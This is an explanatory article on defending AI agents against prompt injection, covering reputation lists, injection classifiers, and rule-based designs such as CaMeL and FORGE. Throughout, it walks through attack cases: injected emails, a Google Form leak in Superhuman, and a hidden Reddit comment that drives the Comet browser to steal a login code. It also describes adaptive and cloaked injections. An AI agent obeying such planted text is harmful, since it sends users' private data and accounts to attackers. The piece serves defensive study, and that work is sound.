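# Can domain reputation or machine-learning classifiers reliably judge injected content in AI agents?

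## What has to be judged, and by what

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants text in material that a large language model will read, and the text leads the model to do something its user never asked for. The attack matters most for AI agents, which are language models that can call tools (a browser, an email account, a command line) to carry out a task. A planted sentence that would make a chatbot give a bad answer can make an agent send away a file. Developers limit the damage with fixed rules on what an agent may do. Many also judge the content, using a reputation list to rate the website or a trained classifier to rate the text itself. Security researchers disagree about whether such judgements add reliable protection.

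Injected content exploits an old weakness. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces it to systems that do not clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Microsoft (2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of a webpage. The application joins the page's text to the user's request and passes the combined text to the model, so the model also receives any instructions on the page.

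### One email in an inbox

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise their inbox. The assistant has tools for reading mail, opening files in the user's cloud drive and sending mail. It reads twenty messages, and the surrounding program adds their text to the model's context alongside the user's request. Nineteen of the messages are ordinary, but the twentieth comes from a stranger and asks for the company's salary file to be sent to an outside address.

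A human assistant would see a stranger's request and ignore it. The model receives the user's request and the stranger's in a single run of text, and position alone does not show which one has authority. If the model follows the stranger's request, it calls the file tool and then the sending tool, with the attacker's address as the recipient. Sending private data to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration. The user gets a tidy summary and may not notice what happened.

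*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition based on almost exactly this situation. A simulated assistant summarised recent emails and had a tool for sending email, and 839 participants wrote emails meant to trigger that tool. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security company Barracuda had found real phishing emails carrying hidden instructions for AI assistants.

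Models often refuse to follow injected instructions, but NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model. This is why there is interest in checks outside the model.

### Source, text and destination

The stranger's email raises three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the source is trustworthy, whether the text is an attack, and whether a given destination is safe to send data to.

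Trusting a source means trusting everyone who can write there. The salary request might come from a domain registered yesterday, or from a colleague's real account that an attacker has taken over. This is a bigger problem on the web, because one site can have thousands of authors. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) lists a review on a booking site and an answer on a question-and-answer site among the places where an attacker can put text without controlling anything else.

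Whether the text is an attack is a separate question, and its wording may not be enough to tell. Office email is full of instructions, most of them legitimate and addressed to the human reader. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an injected email that reads like a routine follow-up about staff restructuring. In tests on ChatGPT, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user had asked for thorough research into the day's emails. OpenAI compares spotting such a message to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

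Judging the destination means checking where the data would go, regardless of the email's wording. This check can also fail. When asked to summarise recent mail, the assistant in the email program Superhuman followed an injected message and submitted the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker's Google Form. Willison, in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, attributes the leak to a rule that let the program load images from docs.google.com. Google Forms are on the same domain and store whatever data is submitted to them, so the attacker could collect the emails through a form on a reputable domain. Superhuman has since issued a fix.

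OpenAI connects these questions by describing an attack as needing both a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Removing either one stops the attack. Judging the destination correctly would therefore protect the salary file even if the email had fully misled the assistant. It would not stop an injection that deletes calendar entries or falsifies the summary, because no data leaves in those cases.

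All three questions depend on user delegation, meaning what the user has authorised. If the user had written "send the salary file to our accountant", the same outgoing message could be correct. Vague requests make authorisation harder to establish. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises against telling an agent to review one's emails and take whatever action is needed, because such a broad instruction makes it easier for planted instructions to redirect the agent.

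### The checks, in the order the inbox meets them

A deterministic policy is a set of fixed rules that ordinary code enforces outside the model. It always gives the same verdict for the same action and the same data labels. Domain reputation is a judgement about a whole website or mail domain, based on its history, age, category or popularity. An injection classifier, or detector, is a trained model that scores how likely a text is to contain an injection. Microsoft calls a defence deterministic if it can guarantee that a particular attack fails, and probabilistic if it only makes the attack less likely to succeed. It counts its own classifier, Prompt Shields, as probabilistic.

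Some checks run before the assistant reads anything. A reputation list could keep the stranger's message out of the summary if the sending domain had a bad record. A company can also set a fixed rule, such as one that stops Microsoft 365 Copilot from summarising files with a given sensitivity label. If the salary file had that label, the assistant could not summarise it for anyone, including a user with a good reason to ask.

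The classifier runs after the mail tool returns the text and before the text enters the model's context. Liu explains that if the score exceeds a set threshold, the system either drops the text or stops the task and asks a human. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes a gentler version for its Gemini assistant, which leaves out the flagged emails and answers from the rest. Some systems instead use a general-purpose language model, known as an LLM judge, which costs much more per email.

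The last chance to check is just before the assistant acts. An egress control limits which outside addresses a program may send data to, usually through an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations with everything else refused. Nylas, a company that sells email connections to software developers, recommends an allowlist for every recipient field. The stranger's address is not on the list, so the forward fails whatever the model concluded. Nylas estimates that most internal agents have fewer than 20 addresses to write to, which would keep the list short, but an assistant that answers customers would need a longer one. Reputation can also be checked at this stage. Google compares links with Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous sites, and removes suspicious ones from Gemini's answer.

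Fixed rules can take forms other than lists. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) includes user confirmation and limits on how tools may be chained together among Google's deterministic defences. *Agentic Email* describes a stricter arrangement, in which the agent can read mail but has no connection to the internet, and leaves its drafts in a plain text file for a person to review. A research design called CaMeL builds the whole agent around fixed rules.

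A deterministic rule always produces the same result for the same input, but that result can be wrong. Superhuman's rule was deterministic, and its result for Google Forms was wrong. Similarly, a domain reputation lookup can be deterministic even though the rating it returns is a guess.

It also matters whether a check tightens or relaxes the policy. A tightening check can only refuse what the policy would allow. If a classifier drops suspicious emails and the allowlist stays in force, an attack that the classifier misses still has to get past the allowlist. But if a clean score lets the assistant write to a new address without asking the user, the check is relaxing the policy by allowing what it would otherwise refuse. A single miss then opens a route that the fixed rule had closed, so a relaxing check needs much better evidence that it works.

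### Counting a classifier's errors

A classifier's score usually runs from 0 to 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the system flags a text. In an invented example of five emails, two are attacks, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three are harmless, with scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags one of the two attacks, a true positive rate of 50%, and one of the three harmless emails, a false positive rate of 33%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the false positive and still catches one attack. Lowering it to 0.3 catches both attacks but brings the false positive back.

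AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The five emails form six pairs of one attack and one harmless message. The attack scores higher in five of those pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

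The share of attacks a detector catches and the share of harmless prompts it wrongly flags each mean little without the other. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) describes tests in which a detector called Deepset v2 caught 99.8% of attacks but wrongly flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. ProtectAI Guard v2 flagged 4.2% of the harmless prompts but caught only 8% of the injections hidden in outside material.

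A classifier can also have a respectable AUROC and still make useless decisions. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) ran the larger version of Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier that Meta publishes, on 47,611 test items and measured an AUROC of 0.757. At the default threshold of 0.5, it flagged only 6.8% of the attacks but 10% of the harmless items. The missed attacks had an average score of about 0.01, and most harmless texts must have scored lower still, so the useful part of the ranking was far below the threshold. Most of the attacks came from one benchmark, so the exact figures are specific to that mix of test items. But the gap between ranking and decisions is general enough that *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) treats ranking and the decision to allow or block as separate measurements.

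One way to measure false positives and caught attacks together is to fix the false positive rate at a low level, often 1%, and report how many attacks the detector still catches. Liu did this with PIGuard, a 2025 classifier, on AgentDojo, a widely used test environment in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while some tool results carry injections. PIGuard caught 2.1% of the injections. The false positive rate must be low because real inboxes hold far more harmless messages than attacks, so even a small rate produces many false alarms.

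Attack success rate is the share of attacks that reach their goal against the whole system. An email that gets past a detector may still fail. In the main phase of Abdelnabi and colleagues' competition, participants made about 371,000 submissions, and about 180,000 reached the model undetected. Only about 3,000 of those led the model to send the right content to the right address, which is less than 1% of all submissions.

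An attack's success rate depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. NIST staff tested five kinds of hijacking against an agent built on a Claude model from October 2024. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each to 80% with 25. That model is now old, but the reason for the rise still applies. A language model's output varies from run to run, so an attacker who can easily repeat a failed attack may succeed on a later try.

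It depends even more on whether the attacker responds to the defence. A static attack is fixed before the defence is known, whereas an attacker revises an adaptive attack until it gets through. The strongest ready-made attack against the same Claude model succeeded 11% of the time. NIST and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model, developing them on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and testing them on others. The best of these succeeded 81% of the time.

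### What "reliable" can mean

In the weakest sense of "reliable", a check stops careless attackers, who send everyone the same text without considering the defenses. Tests on static attacks measure this, provided the detector's training data did not include the same examples. This level of reliability is still useful. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and few people would give up their spam filter just because a determined fraudster can get around it.

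A much stronger claim is that the check holds against an attacker who adapts. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that only this counts as robustness, and that the test should assume an attacker who knows the design and has ample computing power. Someone attacking the inbox needs less than that. They could open an account with the same assistant, email drafts to it until one works, and send that one to the victim. To get past a reputation list, they might look for a well-regarded site where strangers can post.

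The remaining sense is whether the false alarms are tolerable for a user who is not under attack. One of Liu's banking tasks involves changing a password, and the tool replies with a short confirmation. PIGuard gave this reply the maximum score of 1.00. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs, which would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks, because a task usually needs several tool calls and one flag ends it.

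When an agent summarizes an inbox, a false alarm leaves a genuine email out of the summary. Gemini users then see a notice that some content "was excluded for security reasons", according to a Google help page. How many false alarms a person will tolerate depends on what a flag triggers. A confirmation request takes one click, but a dropped message might have been about an unpaid bill.

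## What fixed rules settle and what they leave open: the CaMeL design

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a design that protects an agent without deciding whether any text is an attack. CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions, and it applies fixed rules to the tool calls in the plan.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) traces the design to two older ideas. Willison's 2023 dual-LLM pattern splits an agent's work between a privileged model, which plans and can trigger actions, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. Information-flow control, from the 1970s, attaches labels to data and tracks them through a program.

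### One task, line by line

Suppose a user writes: "Find our new accountant's address in Priya's latest email and send the salary file there." The privileged model sees this request and the list of tools, but not the email. It turns the request into a short program, which in this invented case might look like this:

```
email    = latest_email(sender="Priya")
address  = ask_quarantined_model("the accountant's email address", email)
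salaries = open_file("salaries")
send_email(to=address, attachment=salaries)
```

The program is complete before any software opens Priya's email. An injected instruction to delete the calendar therefore cannot be carried out, because no line of the program touches the calendar.

A restricted interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the program. At the second line, it passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer in a variable. The quarantined model may well follow an injection in the email, but the most it can do is return a wrong value.

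A wrong value can still do harm. If an attacker has taken over Priya's account, the email may give the attacker's address as the accountant's. CaMeL deals with this by attaching "capabilities" to every value, which record where the value came from and who may read it. Here the address is recorded as coming from Priya's email, and the salary file has a list of its permitted readers.

At the last line, the interpreter checks the policy for the sending tool. *CaMeLoT* describes these policies as Python functions that receive the proposed call, its arguments and their capabilities, and return "allow" or "deny". If the company's rule lets attachments go only to permitted readers, the interpreter blocks the attacker's address, however plausible the email was. It also blocks the real accountant's address if nobody has added her to the list. The user can then approve the action by hand.

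The labels cover two properties. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) defines integrity as whether data is trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality as whether it is public or secret. When a program combines values, the result takes the more restrictive label, so a sentence built from trusted and untrusted text counts as untrusted. If the confidentiality labels are lists of permitted readers, the result keeps only the readers common to both lists. For example, if a report merges a file for Alice and Priya with a file for Priya and Tom, only Priya may read the report.

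### What the design achieves on AgentDojo

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in four suites (banking, Slack, travel and office work) and 629 security cases, each pairing a user task with an injection. Utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes, with or without an attack.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises CaMeL's published results. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, against 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. No injection within its threat model succeeded. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that filter text or adjust the prompt, because the programs it generates are longer than ordinary tool requests.

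The phrase "within its threat model" excludes two injections that did succeed. Garby, Gordon and Sands explain in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (2026) that one altered a document the user had told the agent to follow when making a payment. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text matching counted the quotation as a successful attack.

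Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL on the banking suite, which has 16 user tasks and nine injections for each, and repeated each run three times. With GPT-5.2 and no attack, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with its policy checks off and 18 of 48, or 37.5%, with them on. With MiMo-v2.5, turning the checks on reduced completed runs from 34 to 18. Garby and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with their own system, many of the attacked runs did not finish, and the confidence intervals are wide. The difference between 37.5% and 77% is not a failed replication, because the models and sets of tasks differ. But the paper cites another group's test that also found a low completion rate, with CaMeL completing 7 of 21 Slack tasks with policies on.

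With the checks on, CaMeL blocked the attack in all 588 completed runs across the two models. With the checks off, it blocked all but 5 of 622. Most of the protection on this suite thus came from writing the plan first, and the rules cut utility by about half to stop the remaining 1% of attacks. Garby and colleagues' explanation is that in 97 of the 144 pairs of task and injection, the attack needs a tool call that a program written for the user's task would never contain.

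The rules are still needed. AgentDojo's injections mostly try to give the agent new instructions, which CaMeL's separation defeats. An attacker who knew the design would more likely supply a false address or account number, and only the rules guard against that.

### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

The accountant task suits CaMeL because CaMeL can write the program in advance. It can't do this for "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app", because the agent has to read the list to know which tools it needs.

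Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, make the distinction exact. Let $D$ be the set of states the user's data might be in, and let $S_t(d)$ be the set of action sequences that solve task $t$ when the data is in state $d$. An action sequence here means the tool calls and the final answer, leaving out queries to the model. The task is data independent if

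$$\bigcap_{d \in D} S_t(d) \neq \varnothing,$$

which means that at least one sequence works whatever the data turns out to be. If no such sequence exists, the agent has to look at the data before it can choose its actions, and an attacker who wrote some of that data may influence the choice.

FIDES, a system from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, handles part of this problem. It stores untrusted tool results in variables that are hidden from the planning model. When the planning model needs something from a variable, it can query a quarantined model whose answer must fit a fixed format, such as yes or no. It can also open the variable, but the whole conversation then counts as untrusted and the policy blocks any further consequential actions. With policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more AgentDojo tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1.

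Some tasks give the untrusted text full authority. One banking task in AgentDojo tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When Garby and colleagues ran it on CaMeL with the policies off, the privileged model wrote a program that called the matching tool for each instruction in the file. The program satisfied the request but gave control to whoever had written the file, so the separation between the two models, though still in place, offered no protection.

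If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file and an attacker has replaced the file, the agent will pay the wrong account. Garby and colleagues found that four independently built systems, including CaMeL and FIDES, had failures on AgentDojo that were instances of this case or the hotel reviews case. They conclude that such cases mark a limit of information-flow defences in general. To refuse the payment, some part of the system would have to judge from the bill's content that it was suspicious.

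### False content in a summary

Rules about tool calls also don't cover harm caused by the text the user reads. Suppose an email falsely states that a supplier has changed its bank, and the user asks for a summary of the inbox. CaMeL can stop the email from triggering a payment, but it can't keep the false statement out of the summary, and the user may then make the payment personally. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's stated goals exclude this kind of harm, and they expect it to matter more as people act on more agent-written text.

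### Who writes the policy

CaMeL's guarantee depends on the quality of its policies, and someone has to write one for each sensitive tool. That work does not transfer easily between settings. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) tested several defences on two benchmarks but ran CaMeL on only one. CaMeL's typed interpreter and benchmark-specific policies would not fit the other's generic setup unless the testers replaced the core of the defence.

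*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes this limit in FORGE, a system that checks each action against rules written in the logic language Datalog. If the policy permits an unsafe action, FORGE permits it too. FORGE can use a language model to translate ordinary English instructions into rules, but the translation may drop a clause, misstate a condition or add a rule that the instructions do not support. Palumbo and colleagues therefore check that every requirement has at least one rule and that every rule corresponds to a requirement.

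The choice of policy also affects how much work the agent can still do. On AgentDojo, an agent whose only defense was repeating the user's request in its prompt completed 83.7% of tasks without an attack. Adding FORGE's policy reduced attack success from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also reduced utility to 62.5%. A more conventional information-flow policy gave about the same security but reduced utility to 33.2%. A carefully written policy can evidently recover much of the lost utility without giving up protection, though utility with FORGE was still about 21 percentage points lower than without it.

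Even a good policy needs correct labels. These systems generally treat the user's own message as trusted, which is a mistake if someone has tricked the user into pasting in an attacker's text. Narisetty and colleagues add that in FIDES, data counts as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

The code that tracks the labels can also have errors. Garby and colleagues found that when a CaMeL program inserted an untrusted value into a longer string, the result lost its untrusted mark. They also describe a subtler leak. If a secret determines whether a program changes a variable, then leaving the variable unchanged reveals something about the secret, but CaMeL updates the label only when the change takes place. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two other side channels, which let information escape without any forbidden tool call. None of these leaks requires a model to misjudge a text. They are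 programming problems that developers can in principle find and fix. In response, Garby and colleagues present a small programming language, the LLMbda calculus, with machine-checked proofs that its tracking rules are sound.

### Endorsement

An agent that could never act on untrusted data would be of little use with email. Endorsement means deliberately treating a value from an untrusted source as trusted. In the accountant example, the user endorses the address by approving it after the refusal.

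FIDES can automatically endorse a value based on its type. A free-text answer from the quarantined model can contain anything, including new instructions, whereas a yes-or-no answer carries only one bit of information. Garby and colleagues give the example of an agent that sorts incoming email and uses the category as the subject of its reply. The quarantined model picks the category from a fixed list, and the program endorses it. With $n$ possible categories, the attacker controls at most $\log_2 n$ bits, or three bits for eight categories. The attacker may be able to change "urgent" to "general" but cannot write their own sentence in the subject line.

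Limiting the quarantined model to a small set of answers does not always make the risk small. If its answer decides whether to pay an invoice, the attacker needs to control only one bit. The value's type limits what the attacker can express, but the policy author still has to consider what the agent will do with each answer.

The LLMbda calculus makes every endorsement a visible step in the program, so a reviewer can find it. Its proofs also show that endorsing a value affects only integrity, so an attacker who benefits from a bad endorsement may cause a wrong action but cannot use the endorsement itself to extract a secret.

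Garby and colleagues tested how endorsement affects an agent called Randori on the banking suite, with its rules always on. Using the model Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 36 of 48 unattacked runs when its programs could endorse values and 30 of 48 when they could not. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 31 and 26. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs, and in both the agent had endorsed the contents of a replaced payment file. Forbidding that endorsement blocks the attack but also stops the agent from paying a genuine bill from a file.

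### Two ways to add a judge

A classifier might help in cases like the replaced bill, because the rules cannot distinguish a real bill from a fake one. What the classifier can safely contribute depends on whether it tightens or relaxes the policy.

Let $P$ be the set of actions the policy allows and $J$ the set the judge classifies as clean. With a tightening check, the agent can perform only the actions in $P \cap J$, so even an attacker who gets every action classified as clean can do no more than the policy alone allows. With a relaxing check, the agent can perform any action in $P \cup J$, and for actions outside $P$ the guarantee is only as strong as the judge.

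If an attacker makes 1,000 attempts at an action the policy forbids and the judge misses 5% of them, none succeeds in the tightening arrangement and about 50 succeed in the relaxing one. The 5% figure is optimistic if it was measured on attacks written without knowledge of the judge, because Nasr and colleagues got past most of the twelve defences they tested more than 90% of the time.

FORGE shows how a system can enforce the safe arrangement. Policy writers can connect classifiers to its rules, and any denial overrides every rule that allows the action. A classifier used in a denial rule can therefore only tighten the policy. If the default is to refuse, a classifier used in an "allow" rule can loosen the policy by approving an action that no other rule would have approved, though explicit denials still hold. A reviewer can tell which role a classifier has from the rule it appears in.

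Tightening has a drawback, because each false alarm blocks an action that the policy would have allowed. An attacker might provoke false alarms, for example by sending text that makes the classifier reject a genuine invoice. This wouldn't let the attacker make the agent do anything new, but the invoice would go unpaid.

When a system asks the user to approve an action its rules refused, the user becomes the judge of whether to relax those rules. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests cause confirmation fatigue, in which people approve without reading, and that attackers can try to deceive the person approving. When CaMeL refuses the accountant's address and then asks the user for approval, the protection depends on how carefully the user checks the request.

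### Rules against attackers who adapt

AgentDojo's standard injections are static, so good results on them may be weak evidence of how well a system resists an attacker who has studied its rules. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the papers on CaMeL, FIDES and similar systems base most of their main security claims on such fixed tests, as the papers on detectors did before adaptive attacks broke those detectors. In June 2026 they ran an adaptive test on one rule-based system, Progent.

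Progent uses a language model to derive a list of permitted tools and arguments from the user's request, and ordinary code then enforces the list. In the tested configuration, the model could also revise the list as the agent worked, including widening it if a tool result looked benign. This revision step is a relaxing check, and the adaptive attack targeted it by presenting the malicious action as a necessary step that the user had already authorised.

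The test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write Progent's policies. It covered eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites, and everything was repeated three times. The average attack success rate was 25.8% without a defence, 4.2% with Progent against the standard attack, and 2.6% with Progent against the adaptive one. Utility under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1% with Progent, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

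Narisetty and colleagues say the result is consistent with fixed rules being a harder target than detectors, but does not establish it. They tried one hand-written attack on one weak model. The attack's disguise may also have made the injected order less forceful and the agent less likely to follow it, in which case 2.6% reflects a weak attack as much as a strong defence. In the office suite no attack succeeded even without Progent, which leaves only two informative suites. In banking, attack success rose from 1.9% to 3.7% under the adaptive attack. Narisetty and colleagues dismiss the rise as within one standard deviation, but it is larger than both deviations they report (0.7 and 1.3 points). The work has not been peer reviewed, and their company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the same principle.

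In October 2026, Cardei, Pinto and colleagues ran a stronger test in *Only What You've Signed Up For*. Their system, CoDA, is for diffusion language models, which produce a whole passage at once and refine it over many steps instead of writing word by word. At each step, CoDA suppresses tool names, recipients and other sensitive values that the policy does not permit, so the agent's output converges on a permitted action. The attacker was a program that had up to 100 attempts per case and rewrote its injection after seeing how the agent responded.

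The study compared two kinds of policy. People refined the "oracle" policies over several rounds, starting from a model's draft. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each wrote the other kind once, from the user's request and the tool descriptions. Neither kind could change during the task. The table gives attack success rates for DiffusionGemma, the stronger of the two open models tested.

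| AgentDojo suite | No defence, static attack | No defence, adaptive attack | Oracle policy, adaptive attack | Model-written policies, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 7.5% | 77.8% | 0% | 9.0–12.5% |
| Slack | 5.3% | 95.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Travel | 0% | 74.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Office work | 0.2% | 28.6% | 0% | 0% |

The first two columns show that static tests can badly understate the danger. On the travel tasks, attacks on the undefended agent succeeded 0% of the time in the first column and 74% in the second. No attacks succeeded against the oracle policies in any of the tests, including those on a second model, LLaDA-2 Mini. On that model, attacks succeeded against the model-written policies in 8.3% to 13.9% of banking cases and up to 3.7% of Slack cases.

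The attacker could not have influenced the model-written policies, because the models that wrote them were never exposed to an injection. Attacks succeeded because the policies allowed too much. Utility in the banking suite fits this explanation: it was 44.4% under the oracle policies and 50.7% to 54.9% under the model-written ones. CoDA's design may also have contributed. In the banking and Slack suites, where all the breaches occurred, CoDA stops restricting an argument such as the recipient if it cannot work out which values the user authorised. In the other two suites, it withholds the action until it can work this out. But the oracle policies ran under the same arrangement without a breach, so the design cannot be the whole cause.

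Cardei and colleagues also tested a guardrail in which a language model judges the agent's behaviour according to a prompt. In banking, 6.3% of adaptive attacks got past it, fewer than got past any of the three model-written policies, and the guardrail also had higher utility. Fixed rules that enforce a loose policy therefore may not do better than a judge. The researchers call the oracle policies an upper bound rather than a deployable method, because people refined them using test results. The 0% result shows that enforcement can hold when the policy is right, but not how an organisation would get the right policy for each new request.

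### How far such designs are in use

The evidence on complete designs of this kind comes from prototypes. Developers who use CaMeL must rebuild their agent around its interpreter, and those who use FIDES must adopt its planner, for which Microsoft's researchers have released the code and a tutorial. Narisetty and colleagues say that adding rules to existing agents is a solved problem "at least in prototype", because Progent can run as a proxy between an agent and its tools, and FORGE intercepts actions without changing how the agent reasons. Palumbo and colleagues have tried FORGE on the OpenClaw agent and on Copilot Chat in the VS Code editor, where it required a security scan before the agent could publish code. In their customer-service tests, FORGE took a median of under a millisecond to approve or refuse an action, so most of the work in using such a system is likely to be writing the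 policies.

Products more often use separate fixed rules than a complete design. For example, Gavish describes confirmation steps and limits on chaining tools for Google Workspace, neither of which requires tracking the origin of every value.

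## Judging a page by its site: injections on reputable websites

A fixed rule about websites needs a list of sites. A company can write that list by hand if its agent uses a dozen sites, but an agent that browses the open web will reach pages nobody at the company has seen. Web reputation services already rate sites, and software can look up a page's address with them before the agent reads the page.

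### How a reputation service reaches a verdict

Reputation services predate AI agents and were built to protect people from malicious downloads and from phishing pages, which imitate real login pages to collect passwords. Google Safe Browsing is one of the best known, and several major browsers check the addresses users visit against its lists. A listing can cover a single page or a whole site.

Reputation services base their verdicts partly on reports of suspicious pages from users and companies. They also use crawlers, which are programs that visit pages automatically, to look for copied logos, password forms on the wrong domain and files that match known malware. A service may also consider when someone registered the domain, which other sites share its server and how many people visit it. A copy of a bank's login page on a domain registered yesterday can therefore get a bad rating before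 it has deceived anyone. Commercial services also sort sites into categories such as gambling or banking, so a company can block a whole category.

A blocklist can't include a page that nobody has reported or crawled, so there is always some delay between the start of an attack and the listing. Phishers exploit this delay by moving to new domains. They also use cloaking, showing a harmless page to crawlers and the phishing page to victims.

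Injections are harder for these services to detect than phishing pages, because an injection is only text and needs no password form or download. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, collected 15,387 injections from public websites and found that about 87% were invisible to people. Most of these were in places that browsers never display, such as comments in the page's code. Others were in the page itself, in tiny type or a colour that matched the background. Visitors are unlikely to report text they cannot see. A site can also use cloaking to show an injection only to visitors that look like AI agents.

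### A comment on Reddit

Even a perfectly informed reputation service would have trouble with a site where strangers can post. In August 2025, *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, described an attack on Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant from the AI company Perplexity. The attack was a demonstration by Chaikin and Sahib, who work for Brave, the maker of a competing browser.

In the demonstration, a comment on a Reddit post contains an injection behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. The user asks Comet to summarise the page, and Comet passes part of the page to its language model without separating it from the user's request. Comet then follows the comment's instructions to look up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, have Perplexity send a one-time login code, read the code in the user's Gmail, and post the address and code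 as a reply on Reddit. The attacker can use them to take over the Perplexity account.

Reddit is old and very popular and would deserve a good rating. But the same rating applies to every comment on the site, so it cannot distinguish the malicious comment from the harmless ones around it. The attacker only needed to open an account, without damaging Reddit's reputation or breaking into its servers.

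Checking the reputation of the other sites would not have helped either, because the assistant visited only Reddit, Perplexity and Gmail. It sent out the stolen code in a Reddit reply, which an allowlist that included Reddit would have let through.

Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which stops code on one site from reading data on another, so a Reddit page normally cannot read someone's Gmail. Chaikin and Sahib point out that this policy gives no protection when an AI assistant does the reading, because the assistant moves between sites with the user's own logins.

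Brave reported the problem on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity released a first fix two days later, but it was incomplete. Tests on 13 August suggested that the problem was gone, but after publishing their account on 20 August, Chaikin and Sahib found that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack. According to *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, later disclosures showed that the problem was not confined to one careless product.

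Chaikin and Sahib propose separating the user's request from the page's text, comparing each planned action with the request, asking the user before sensitive actions, and keeping agentic browsing apart from ordinary browsing. None of these four remedies involves rating the site, and the first treats all page content as untrusted, whichever site it comes from.

### Who writes injections on the public web

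Khodayari and colleagues used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to study how often strangers plant injections on other people's sites. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from October 2025 for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches by hand, individually or in groups. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections. These were on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million addresses searched.

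The researchers also worked out who wrote each one. In the table, "contributors" are people who supply content that a platform hosts, such as job advertisements.

| Who wrote the injection | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
| Contributors | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users, in comments and similar posts | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

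Site operators are responsible for most of the injections, which seems to favour judging a page by its site. The case is weaker when counting hosts (roughly, websites), because on 106 of the 285 hosts, or 37%, someone other than the operator wrote the injections.

More than half of the operators' injections (5,408) were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. Many agents never pass headers to their model. Contributors and commenters account for about 35% of the injections that were not in headers.

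Reputation services often treat a site's popularity as a sign of safety, and it is a partial guide. Injection rates were lower among the 10,000 most popular domains and rose sharply beyond rank 100,000. But some kinds of site, including job listings, shopping and web hosting, had elevated rates even near the top of the ranking. Many of these sites publish other people's text, as Reddit does. Banking and air travel sites had comparatively low rates.

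Most of the injections were not attempts to harm an agent's user. The largest group, with 8,469 cases across all the study's sources, was meant to make a model produce garbage such as strings of random numbers. Thousands more were instructions to AI systems not to reuse the site's content, or tests of whether a visitor was a bot. Only 13 were attempts to steal data. Much of this looks like a dispute between website owners and the companies that collect their text. A reputation service that listed every site with an injection would block many sites whose owners were only protecting their work.

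Google had similar findings in a study of Common Crawl published in April 2026. Its researchers first searched for common injection phrases. They then used Google's Gemini model to classify the purpose of each suspicious text and whether it fitted the surrounding document, and people reviewed the results. The Gemini step was necessary because most of the initial matches were harmless, often research papers or security articles that quoted injections as examples.

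The injections that remained were of several kinds:

- pranks, such as telling an assistant to change its tone
- guidance on how to summarise the page for readers
- promotion of a business over its competitors
- attempts to keep AI agents away, including one that sent them to a page of endless text
- attempts to steal data
- attempts to delete the files on a user's computer

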